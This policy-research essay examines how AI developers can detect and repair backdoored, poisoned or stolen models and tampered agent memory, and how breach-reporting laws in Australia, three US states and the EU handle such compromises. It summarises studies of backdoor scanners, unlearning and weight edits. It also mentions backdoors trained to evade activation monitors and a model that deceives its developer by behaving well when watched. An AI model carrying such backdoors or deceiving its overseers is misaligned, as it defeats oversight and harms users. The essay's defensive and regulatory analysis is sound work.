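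Specialised detectors do much better, mostly because they assume something about the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, developed a scanner for Microsoft that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. It gets the model to reproduce memorised text, looks for recurring phrases, and checks whether any of them changes the model's outputs and internal activity in a characteristic way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, for backdoors that always produce the same output, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models, with up to 14 billion weights, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

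Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an intruder planted a backdoor of this type. The scanner misses 12% of such backdoors, so a clean scan would lower that chance to about 11%, which is a big improvement but still a risk that few people would call safe.

The scanner is also likely to miss more backdoors if the trigger is a subject instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's first step on a model with such a backdoor. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the subject. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used the model's internal activity instead, and could identify triggers of this kind in simple test models but not in more realistic ones.

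A developer that has clean models for comparison can inspect a suspect model's weights directly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a suspect model with how it changed clean ones. The method at first wrongly flagged two of six clean models, which the researchers had trained with smaller adjustments than usual. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. But these models were small, and the developer of a single very large model may have no similar models to compare it with.

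Customers who can't see a model's weights have to look for a compromise in its outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests a method that feeds a model's outputs back to it as new inputs. The method found a trigger in 23 of 1,067 tries on backdoored models and raised false alarms in 2 of 1,185 tries on clean ones. If every try has the same chance of success, an investigator needs about 137 tries to be 95% sure of finding a trigger. On a clean model, that many tries would produce at least one false alarm about 21% of the time.

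Detection methods score highest on the backdoors that are most convenient to look for. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, tested a method called BAIT on backdoors that make a model respond to one fixed sentence with another. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that BAIT scored 0.98 on average, meaning it would rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one 98% of the time. Rival methods averaged 0.61, and guessing would give 0.5.

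Hughes and colleagues set a harder and more realistic task. Their investigator has the weights and knows what kind of harm to look for, but has no training data or clean version of the model and can't be sure there is a backdoor. The most successful method tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and ranked them by how often each one set off the harmful behaviour. The researchers had included the real trigger in the list, and it ranked first in 14 of 28 configurations, but a real investigator might never think of it. One of their backdoors had no trigger phrase and made the model hostile whenever a particular public figure came up, so nobody would find it by trying random words. None of their methods reliably found every backdoor.

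Monitoring a model in use can catch a backdoor when it activates. In models built for experiments, monitors that read the model's internal activity have distinguished triggered from normal behaviour almost perfectly. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cautions that an attacker who knows about a monitor could train the backdoor to evade it.

### Compromised agents

A compromise of an AI agent may not show up in any single output. Suppose an attacker plants a false entry about a supplier in a purchasing agent's memory in January. The agent relies on the entry in March when it updates its notes, and in September it pays an invoice to the wrong account. Each step looks normal on its own. The finance department sees the payment, the company that runs the agent can see its memory, and the payment provider sees only a valid instruction. Someone has to combine these records to detect the attack.

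Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on advice from 23 experts, want a report to describe the whole path to the incident. It would include the agent's messages and instructions, what it read from and wrote to memory, where outside data came from, and which tools it used rather than which it was allowed to use. It would also record whose permissions the agent was using at each step, how much freedom it had in practice, and what it exchanged with other agents. These records need protection against tampering, since a compromised agent may be able to alter its own logs. Sometimes an investigator will find no faulty component, because every part worked as designed and the problem arose from how the parts interacted.

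Current law requires much less. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify that the logs must cover tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. In the example of the purchasing agent, the company could delete the January records in July, two months before the payment. It would know about the loss but might never learn how the false entry got there, or whether the attacker had planted others. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

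Companies can keep logs for longer than the minimum, and those with valuable agents probably should. But full records of everything an agent reads take up a lot of storage and contain personal data, which the GDPR requires organisations to limit. Pustozerova and colleagues treat how long to keep logs as an open question.

### What a 30-day assessment can establish

If a law gave AI developers Australia's 30-day assessment period, the result would depend heavily on what they suspected.

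| Suspicion | Main evidence | Likely position on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Recent theft of weights | Access and traffic logs | Usually a clear answer |
| Theft older than the logs | Other traces of the intruder | Access confirmed, copying unresolved |
| Copying through the interface | Usage and payment records | Pattern and rough volume known, culprit perhaps not |
| Change to a finished model | A hash from before the intrusion | Settled on the first day |
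| Poisoning or a backdoor from training | Scans and behavioural tests | Perhaps confirmed, but not ruled out |
| Compromised agent | Memory, tool and message logs | Depends on whether the logs go back far enough |

A longer assessment period would help little when a developer suspects a backdoor, because no available method can show that a model has no backdoor. Scans take hours or days, and a developer that has run every available one by day 30 will know little more on day 90.

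The usual legal thresholds handle this kind of doubt badly. Under the Australian test, a developer left with an 11% chance of a backdoor could close its assessment and tell nobody, even if the model had millions of users and the backdoor could do great damage. The GDPR's reporting deadline starts running only when a developer is reasonably certain of a breach, and an alarm from a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five does not provide that certainty. The developer could keep testing for weeks after the alarm without counting as aware, and the deadline would never start if nobody triggered the backdoor where the developer could see it.

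Developers are more likely to discover a break-in than a backdoor. Ordinary security tools can reveal an intruder in the system that holds the training data or the weights, even if this takes 14 days or 122. If the reporting period started when the developer discovered unauthorised access, it would run regardless of what scans of the model later found. But it would not start if an attacker only published poisoned documents for the developer to collect, without ever entering the developer's systems.

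## Whether a compromised model can be repaired in time

Discovering a compromise early helps only if the developer can undo the damage. A developer can shut out an intruder or replace a tampered file within hours, but may need months to remove something a model learned in training. It has no way to get stolen weights back. An exemption like section 26WF, which lifts the duty to notify when prompt action has made serious harm unlikely, therefore suits some kinds of compromise much better than others.

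### Cutting off access and withdrawing the model

The first step is usually to revoke the passwords and digital keys that let the intruder in. This can take minutes once the developer knows which ones the intruder used. It has to come before any other repair, because an intruder who still has access can tamper with the repaired model too. Revocation prevents further damage, but it does not delete the intruder's copies of the weights or restore data the intruder has altered.

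If someone may have altered a model, the developer can also withdraw it. When customers use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off or send their requests to an older model, probably within hours. Withdrawal works even if nobody knows what is wrong, since a backdoor can't harm anyone while the model isn't running. But withdrawal makes customers' products stop working or get worse, so a developer with only a suspicion will be reluctant to do it.

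A remedial-action exemption is poorly suited to cases where a developer withdraws a compromised model. Read literally, a rule like section 26WF would excuse a developer that switched off a backdoored model before it harmed anyone, because harm is unlikely while the model is off. But the developer would not have repaired the model, and the risk would return when it was switched back on.

### Restoring an earlier copy

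Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and they keep copies of the finished version. If an intruder has altered the finished weights, restoring a clean copy repairs the model completely. Copying back even a very large model can take less than an hour, and a hash recorded before the intrusion can confirm that the restored file matches the original.

Restoring a copy is harder if the tampering happened during training, because the developer needs a checkpoint from before it began. Gold points out that poisoning may precede any odd behaviour by weeks or months. Suppose a training run takes 225 days and the developer discovers an intruder on the last day. Going back to a safe checkpoint loses about 6% of the run if the intruder got in 14 days earlier, the median for ordinary intrusions, and about 54% if the intruder got in 122 days earlier, the median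 for espionage. If the poisoned documents were in the training data from the start, the developer may have no useful checkpoint it can trust.

### Retraining from scratch

The most thorough remedy is to train the model again without the poisoned data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that the training time of the largest language models has grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. It expects training times to stop growing at around nine months, because a developer planning a longer run would do better to wait for improved chips and methods. Its central estimate for reaching this limit is May 2027, which implies that a run started now takes seven or eight months. The date is uncertain, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

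OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training runs of the models it released, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The rest of its $5 billion research computing budget went to things like experiments, synthetic training data and basic research. A developer that repeats a run already knows which methods work, so it wouldn't have to pay for most of those experiments again.

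Training costs have risen since then. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg estimates that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. That is roughly a doubling every year, well below the 3.5-fold annual growth reported in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The gap may exist because developers disclose little about their newest models. An older Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 still looks plausible.

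Repeating an old run takes less time than these figures suggest. The computing used to train the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, so a model from a year ago needed about a fifth as much as a new one. If the new model would take seven and a half months to train, the developer could repeat the old run on the same machines in about six weeks. Many developers would probably finish the new model instead and retire the compromised one. Either option takes longer than a 30-day assessment period, and a successor trained on the same poisoned documents could acquire the same backdoor.

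Retraining also removes only the poison that the developer has found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that even a retrained model therefore isn't a reliable standard of cleanliness. If an attacker planted 1,000 malicious documents and the developer found 750 of them, the retraining data would still contain 250. That many were enough to install a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues, so the developer could spend months and hundreds of millions of dollars on retraining and still have a backdoored model.

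### Fine-tuning on clean data

Fine-tuning a compromised model on clean examples is far cheaper, but it doesn't work reliably. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, planted six backdoors in versions of two openly available models with about 4 billion weights each. The triggers initially worked about 99% of the time. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions and answers, they still worked 69% of the time on average in one model and 65% in the other. The results varied so widely that fine-tuning must have removed some backdoors almost completely and left others almost intact. Evan Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that a backdoor can also survive safety training, which is meant to teach a model to behave well.

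A developer that knows the trigger can do better by inserting it into the fine-tuning examples and pairing it with normal answers, to teach the model to ignore it. In Kim and colleagues' tests, this cut the backdoors' average success rate to about 29% in both models. In one model, it almost eliminated four of the six backdoors, but the other two still worked 84% and 92% of the time. Those two made the model insert a secret key into code, and the method probably failed on them because the fine-tuning examples were general instructions, not programming tasks. A developer that tested the repaired model only on general questions would have thought the repair had worked.

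### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning is a family of methods for removing the effect of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Researchers developed many of these methods to help companies comply with privacy law by deleting a person's data from a model on request. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one that was never trained on the deleted examples.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight of these methods on a small image classifier and on GPT-2, a language model with 355 million weights that they had fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. In most tests they poisoned 1.5% of the training data. They made the conditions favourable by giving each method the full list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing that the original training had needed.

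No single method matched retraining against every attack. One attack aimed to make the image classifier less accurate. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, accuracy fell to 69.6%, and further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. But further training usually failed when the attack aimed to make the classifier mislabel particular images. Gradient ascent, which runs the training process in reverse on the poisoned examples, helped the image classifier against this targeted attack but helped GPT-2 much less. Against the attack on accuracy, it left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

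Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest why further clean training often fails. They found that, in simpler models, poisoned examples move the weights further than clean ones do, and in a direction almost perpendicular to theirs. More clean training therefore does little to push the weights back.

The researchers also found that a standard check can make a failed repair look successful. The check measures whether a model still handles the deleted examples as if it had trained on them, and most of the methods did well on it. For a more sensitive test, the researchers added faint random noise to some training examples and looked for its influence on the model after the attempted repair. None of the methods had removed that influence completely. A developer could therefore truthfully tell a regulator that its model had passed the standard check while the poison was still affecting it.

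The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards. For a modern model, 10% of the original computing is a lot. After a 225-day training run, that much computing would take about 22 days on the same machines, which is most of a 30-day assessment period.

*MUBox* (2025) reported more success. When the poisoned data was identified in advance, all but five of the unlearning methods it tested neutralised a backdoor without much loss of accuracy. Pawelczyk and colleagues' title is therefore too sweeping if it means that unlearning never removes a backdoor. But the *MUBox* results varied considerably with the type of attack, so a developer that doesn't know exactly how an attacker poisoned its data can't tell in advance whether a given method will work.

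A notification rule may not need the repaired model to be identical to a retrained one. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers use the term "unlearning" too loosely, recommends checking whether the behaviour the poison was meant to cause has gone. That is closer to what a regulator needs to know, but the paper concludes that existing methods often fail this test too.

Developers will also rarely have a complete list of the poisoned examples. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, existing methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. There are exceptions, such as a method that removed a simple backdoor using only a tenth of the poisoned examples.

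### When unlearning moves a backdoor

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) explains that gradient ascent can also redirect a backdoor instead of removing it. For example, a model that sorts news articles into world, sport, business and science might have a backdoor that makes it label any article containing the trigger as sport. Gradient ascent lowers the model's score for "sport" on those articles and raises the other three scores, each in proportion to the probability the model already gives that label, so whichever of the three was slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The model may end up labelling every article with the trigger as business, and a test that counts only how often the trigger still produces "sport" would show a perfect repair.

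Chapagain and colleagues' alternative is to train the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. They measure the difference between the answer probabilities in the two cases with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. If the divergence is at most ε, the trigger can't change the probability of any answer by more than √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02, for example, limits the change to 10 percentage points. They say explicitly that this limit is guaranteed only for the inputs and triggers that the developer has tested.

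### Removing backdoors with known and unknown triggers

The best recent results come from editing the weights directly. Kim and colleagues average a model's internal activity over prompts with the trigger and over prompts without it, then take the difference to get a direction, *b*, that largely captures the backdoor. The simplest edit scales *b* to length 1 and replaces *W*, a table of weights in one layer, with *W* − *b*(*b*ᵀ*W*). The layer then can't add any activity in that direction.

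In one test, a simple edit of this kind increased the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points, because the backdoor's direction overlapped with those the model uses to refuse dangerous requests. With the full method, which protects the refusal directions, the increase was about 6 points. The full method cut the six backdoors' average success rate to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other, with little loss of ability, and it completely stopped the insertion of secret keys. It needs no further training, so it could easily fit into a 30-day assessment. But the developer has to know the trigger, which is often the hardest thing to find.

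In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models with 1 to 8 billion weights, then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In one 8-billion-weight model, training against a trigger that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the other kinds. A control run on clean text alone had no effect, which suggests the improvement came from unlearning a trigger and not just from extra training.

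A developer could try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting one of its own and then training that one away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 attempts at this on an agent with 8 billion weights. The hidden backdoors made the agent take actions such as transferring money or deleting files when it encountered a particular place name, language or network address. Planting the second backdoor erased the first about 56% of the time. In other cases the first survived, or its trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. After the researchers trained the second one away too, the first worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

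That is impressive for a method that doesn't require knowing the trigger. But Huang and colleagues could count their successes only because they had planted the backdoors. A developer facing an unknown backdoor couldn't tell whether the method had worked on its model. The method was also less effective at first when a model had several backdoors, and the internal activity of a repaired model the researchers examined still contained traces of the original trigger.

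### Why stolen weights are different from stolen passwords

A developer can't cancel stolen model weights the way a company can cancel a stolen password. Resetting a password makes the thief's copy worthless because the server stops accepting it, but the weights are the model itself. The thief can run them on any suitable computers without the developer's permission, and the developer can't switch the copies off, change them or reliably find out how many exist.

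Retraining doesn't help either, because even if the developer spends seven months and several hundred million dollars on a new model, the thief still has the old one. Revoking the intruder's credentials and improving security are worth doing, but they protect only what the thief hasn't yet taken. Similarly, when a competitor copies a model by collecting its answers through the public interface, blocking the accounts stops the collection but doesn't affect a model the competitor has already trained on those answers.

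A stolen model loses some of its value as others catch up. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best openly available model in October 2026 was six to seven months behind the best closed ones at carrying out cyber operations. Someone who steals a leading model may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download something similar. This estimate is rough because it covers only one kind of ability, but it suggests that a theft does most of its additional harm in the first few months. A report made after that is much less useful.

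An interrupted theft is the main exception. If the developer cuts off a slow theft early, the thief has only a fraction of the file, which isn't a working model. A thief who takes an encrypted file without the key also has nothing to run. Both outcomes depend on the developer acting before the theft is complete.

### Copies held by customers or released openly

Developers often give other people copies of their models. A bank may run one on its own computers, and anyone can download the weights of an openly released model. If the model turns out to have a backdoor, the developer can replace the file on its website but not the copies people have already downloaded. Customers may also have passed their copies on or fine-tuned them, and the experiments on fine-tuning suggest that the backdoor will often still work afterward.

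If customers have downloaded a compromised model, the repair depends on them, and they can't act unless someone tells them. Exempting the company from notifying them because the model can be repaired would therefore prevent the repair. After a password leak, by contrast, the company can reset every account itself and then argue that its customers have nothing left to do.

The developer also has to decide whether to reveal the trigger. Revealing it would let customers test their copies and perhaps edit the weights, but it would also let attackers exploit any copy that hasn't been repaired. The developer could tell known customers privately first, as software companies often do with security flaws, but it can't do this for people who downloaded the model anonymously.

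### Applying the exemption to four cases

Section 26WF covers only personal information, but its two conditions are fairly easy to adapt to AI models. The remedial action must come before serious harm occurs and must make that harm unlikely. A lawmaker would also want to know whether anyone other than the developer can verify that these conditions are met.

| Case | Does the action come before harm? | Does it make serious harm unlikely? | Can anyone verify that? |
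|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | Perhaps, but the developer may never learn of the harm | No, unless it stopped the thief from getting a usable copy | No, because the thief has the copy |
| Poisoned data caught before release | Yes | Yes, if a clean earlier copy exists | Yes, from hashes and access logs |
| Backdoor found after release | Unclear, unless the logs show whether anyone used the trigger | While the model is withdrawn, yes; after that, only if the repair works; not for copies held by others | Partly: a tester can check known triggers but not unknown ones |
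| Tampered agent memory | Only if the agent hasn't yet acted on the false entry | Usually, if the developer also removes everything derived from it | Usually, if the logs go back far enough |

The exemption makes most sense when the developer repairs the model before release. Suppose a developer finishes the main training of a model in June and saves a copy with its hash. In July, an intruder adds poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data, and a routine check finds them a week before the release. The developer deletes the fine-tuned model, restores the June copy and fine-tunes it again on clean data, which may take days or weeks but not months. Nobody outside the company has used the tampered model, so a notice would give the public nothing to act on. An auditor can compare the restored copy's hash with the one recorded in June and check the access logs to confirm that the intruder arrived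 later.

Even this case depends on dating the intrusion correctly. If the intruder had been inside since April, the June copy may be poisoned too, and its hash would show only that nobody has changed it since June. A developer that keeps the tampered model and relies on unlearning has no comparable proof. The exemption is therefore much easier to defend for a developer that discards the tampered model.

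Repairing an agent's memory can be just as quick. Huang and colleagues note that an attacker can poison the memory without any retraining, and the company that runs the agent can also delete a false entry without retraining. Memory is often ordinary text, so an investigator can read it and compare it with an earlier backup, which is impossible with weights. But the agent may have already used the false entry to write other notes, send messages or make payments. Restoring a backup from before the attack removes those notes but doesn't reverse a payment sent to the wrong account.

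An exemption for timely repair fits a backdoor discovered after release much less well. The developer may not know whether anyone has already used the backdoor, because a request containing the trigger looks like any other unless someone knows what to search for. The developer's repair may also have moved the backdoor or left it partly working. If the method that Huang and colleagues tested works equally well elsewhere, an unknown backdoor has about a one in eight chance of surviving it. Under the Australian test, survival would count as unlikely, however many people use the model.

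Stolen weights are the strongest case against an exemption. Nothing the developer does after the theft changes what the thief can do, so no action could satisfy the second condition. Nobody could check a developer's claim that the thief is a competitor who only wants to save money. The harm may also fall on people with no connection to the developer, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model, who could not trace the harm back to the theft.

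An interrupted theft should be treated differently, and the stricter condition for lost information in the *Privacy Act 1988* would suit it better than the ordinary condition. Applied to a model, the stricter condition would excuse a developer only if the developer's action had stopped a usable copy from leaving its systems. The developer could show this from its traffic logs if they cover the whole intrusion.

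## What the AI reporting laws require

None of the main laws that require AI developers to report incidents has an exemption for timely repair like section 26WF of Australia's Privacy Act. Such an exemption would make little difference in California, New York and Illinois, where a developer has to report stolen or altered model weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so most compromises never become reportable. The EU's AI Act also focuses on harm, but the voluntary code that accompanies it gives developers five days to report the theft of a model's weights. Under the code, a repair changes what the reports contain and when reporting ends, but the developer still has to report.

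### Who the state laws cover

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and developers have had to follow it since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, both take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share a core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, and many of their definitions are identical.

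The reporting duty applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A cloud company that only stores a model's weights has no reporting duty, although it may be the first to notice a theft. The laws don't specify whether a developer counts as knowing what its cloud company knows.

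A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large developers have extra duties, such as publishing a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks.

The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds as the California and Illinois laws. Some summaries describe the New York law as narrower. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, write that it covers only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and that its threshold for a catastrophe is 100 people, but the amended text has neither condition.

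### The definition of a critical safety incident

All three laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the California law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines this as any of four events:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises
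- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

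The definition leaves out most ways an attacker can compromise a model. An attacker can copy a model through its public interface, or plant a false entry in an agent's memory, without accessing the weights. Poisoned training data is harder to classify. It changes the weights, but through the developer's own authorised training run, so the developer could argue that nobody modified the weights without authorisation.

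Even a clear theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to bodily injury. The injury need not be serious, so a developer would have to report a theft that led to one broken wrist. But if a thief used a stolen model to attack banks and caused $2 billion in losses without injuring anyone, the theft probably wouldn't count, even under the rules on model behavior, if the thief directed the model at every step, because it would have acted under human supervision.

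The theft itself would not qualify either, even if the weights were worth more than $1 billion. Loss of intangible property counts, but only if it arises from an incident in which the model did one of the three listed things. The definition might therefore cover a model copying itself out of its developer's systems, though it would not cover a person stealing the same file.

Deception is the only one of the four events that requires no actual harm, and it could cover some backdoors. If an attacker trained a model to behave well whenever it detected monitoring, and the developer discovered this in ordinary use, the model would arguably be using deception to get around the monitoring. The developer would still need evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. A backdoor that inserts advertisements, for example, would not provide it.

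The whistleblower chapter of California's law defines a critical safety incident more broadly. It also counts a theft or alteration of weights that causes property damage or loss, and it covers models below the 10²⁶ threshold. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, because those employees must be responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it does not expand what developers must report. Illinois uses the narrower definition for both purposes.

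### When the injury comes months after the theft

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that an intruder has copied the weights of its best model. On 20 June, criminals use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. At noon on 1 September, investigators give the developer good evidence that the attackers used its model.

In March, when other developers could still check their networks for the same intruder, the state laws do not require the developer to report the theft. Its reports to New York and Illinois are due by noon on 4 September, 187 days after it discovered the theft, and its report to California is due by 16 September. By then, a similar model may be available for anyone to download. If investigators never connect the attack to the stolen model, the developer will never have to report the theft.

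This threshold exempts far more developers than section 26WF would, because the Australian exemption requires effective action. Under the state laws, a developer that has done nothing about a theft does not have to report it until someone gets hurt, however likely the harm is. After that, the developer must report the theft even if it repairs the damage.

A high threshold is defensible because it keeps the number of reports small and because it is usually easier to establish that someone has died than that a thief is likely to cause harm. Other laws may also apply to the theft. A publicly traded developer might have to disclose it to investors under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, and one that provides cloud services in the EU might have to submit an early warning under NIS2.

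But the threshold fits poorly with the purpose California's legislators gave for the duty. Their findings describe timely reports as essential for informing public authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone is such a risk. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but that review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident.

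### When the state deadlines start

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of "discovering" it, but the law doesn't define discovery. HIPAA treats a breach as discovered once a diligent organisation would have discovered it, even if the organisation had not. California therefore leaves developers more room to argue that they had not yet understood their logs.

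Illinois gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when it learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that the incident has occurred. The period starts even if the developer has not concluded that an incident occurred, so a developer in the position of Australian Clinical Labs could not delay the deadline by refusing to believe the evidence. But the reporting section does not require a developer to look for such facts.

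New York has the same 72-hour reasonable-belief test but adds an alternative, under which the 72 hours run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred. The statute joins the two with "or" and doesn't specify which prevails. If a developer could choose the later date, it could hold the evidence for weeks before making the formal finding that starts the 72 hours. The better reading is that the earlier date counts, since the reasonable-belief test would otherwise have no effect.

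All three laws also require the developer to notify an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. In Illinois, this notice is separate from the 72-hour report, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Read literally, this emergency duty would often come too late to help the first victim of a stolen model, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a theft does not become one until someone is injured. A developer that learned that a thief planned to use its model in an attack the next day would have no duty under these laws to warn anyone. After the first injury, it would have 24 hours to warn the authorities about the danger to others. Most developers would surely call the police sooner, but the law should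 not rely on them to do so voluntarily.

### What the reports contain and who reads them

California's reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and New York's go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, developers must report to both the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The public can also file reports in all three states. The authorities must review developers' reports but may ignore those from the public.

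The reports are short. On each state's form, the developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The laws don't require the form to cover technical traces of the attack, which other developers would need to search their own systems, or the steps the developer has taken to repair the damage. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to. A developer can easily meet a 72-hour deadline with so little to write, but the authorities could be left with an uncorrected first impression.

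New York could require a follow-up report by regulation, without new legislation. The act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happened after a critical safety incident.

Reports are exempt from all three states' public records laws. The authorities may share them with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. New York leaves this to the office's discretion. Each state will publish an anonymised annual summary, starting on 1 January 2027 in California, on 1 January 2028 in New York and by 1 January 2029 in Illinois. Because there are so few developers and the definition is so narrow, readers may find it easy to guess which developer an entry is about.

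None of the laws requires a developer to tell its customers about a critical safety incident. This matters most for a backdoor in a model that customers run on their own computers.

A developer may eventually be able to report under federal rules instead of state ones. All three laws let the state designate a federal reporting requirement that is at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that declares its intention to follow the federal requirement then counts as complying with the state's. Developers would still have to send New York a copy of each report at the same time as they send it to the federal authorities. Illinois would accept only a federal system that also required independent audits. CIRCIA, the forthcoming federal rule on cyber incidents, probably would not qualify in any of the three states, because Congress did not design it to address catastrophic risks from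 AI.

### Penalties in the three states

California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to report. New York and Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

The penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue has the same duty to report as larger developers, but the penalty sections of all three laws exclude it. Schwab and colleagues argue that a reporting duty is unenforceable unless it specifies a consequence, so they would consider this a serious gap. It may affect few companies, because training a frontier model costs so much. Even for the smallest developer subject to the penalties, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

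A large developer that conceals a theft could still break other parts of these laws. Its published framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow that framework. It must also not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If a developer never put in place the security measures described in its framework and an intruder stole the weights, the state could penalise that failure if it found out, even though the theft itself was not reportable.

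Illinois will make the discovery of an unreported theft somewhat more likely. From January 2028, when the state's framework requirement begins, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit. The audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers the section on frameworks, not the section on incident reports. An auditor would therefore check whether the developer follows its own procedures for identifying incidents, and might find an unreported theft in the process.

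### The duty in Article 55 of the EU AI Act

*Article 55* of the AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models on the EU market. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Under paragraph 1(c), the provider must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

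This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission gained the power to fine these providers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, that is far more than any of the states can impose.

The definition of a serious incident is in Article 3(49). As DLA Piper (2025) sets out, it is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

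- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU list is broader than the state definition because it includes serious property damage well below $1 billion. But like most of the state definition, it requires actual harm, so an attempted theft that the developer stopped would not count.

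### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

The AI Act gives no number of days for these reports. The numbers come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which the Commission published in July 2025. Commitment 9 of its safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines for a first report according to what the model's involvement led to:

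| Outcome | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. A suspicion "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the outcome is enough. The code allows exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" but doesn't define the term.

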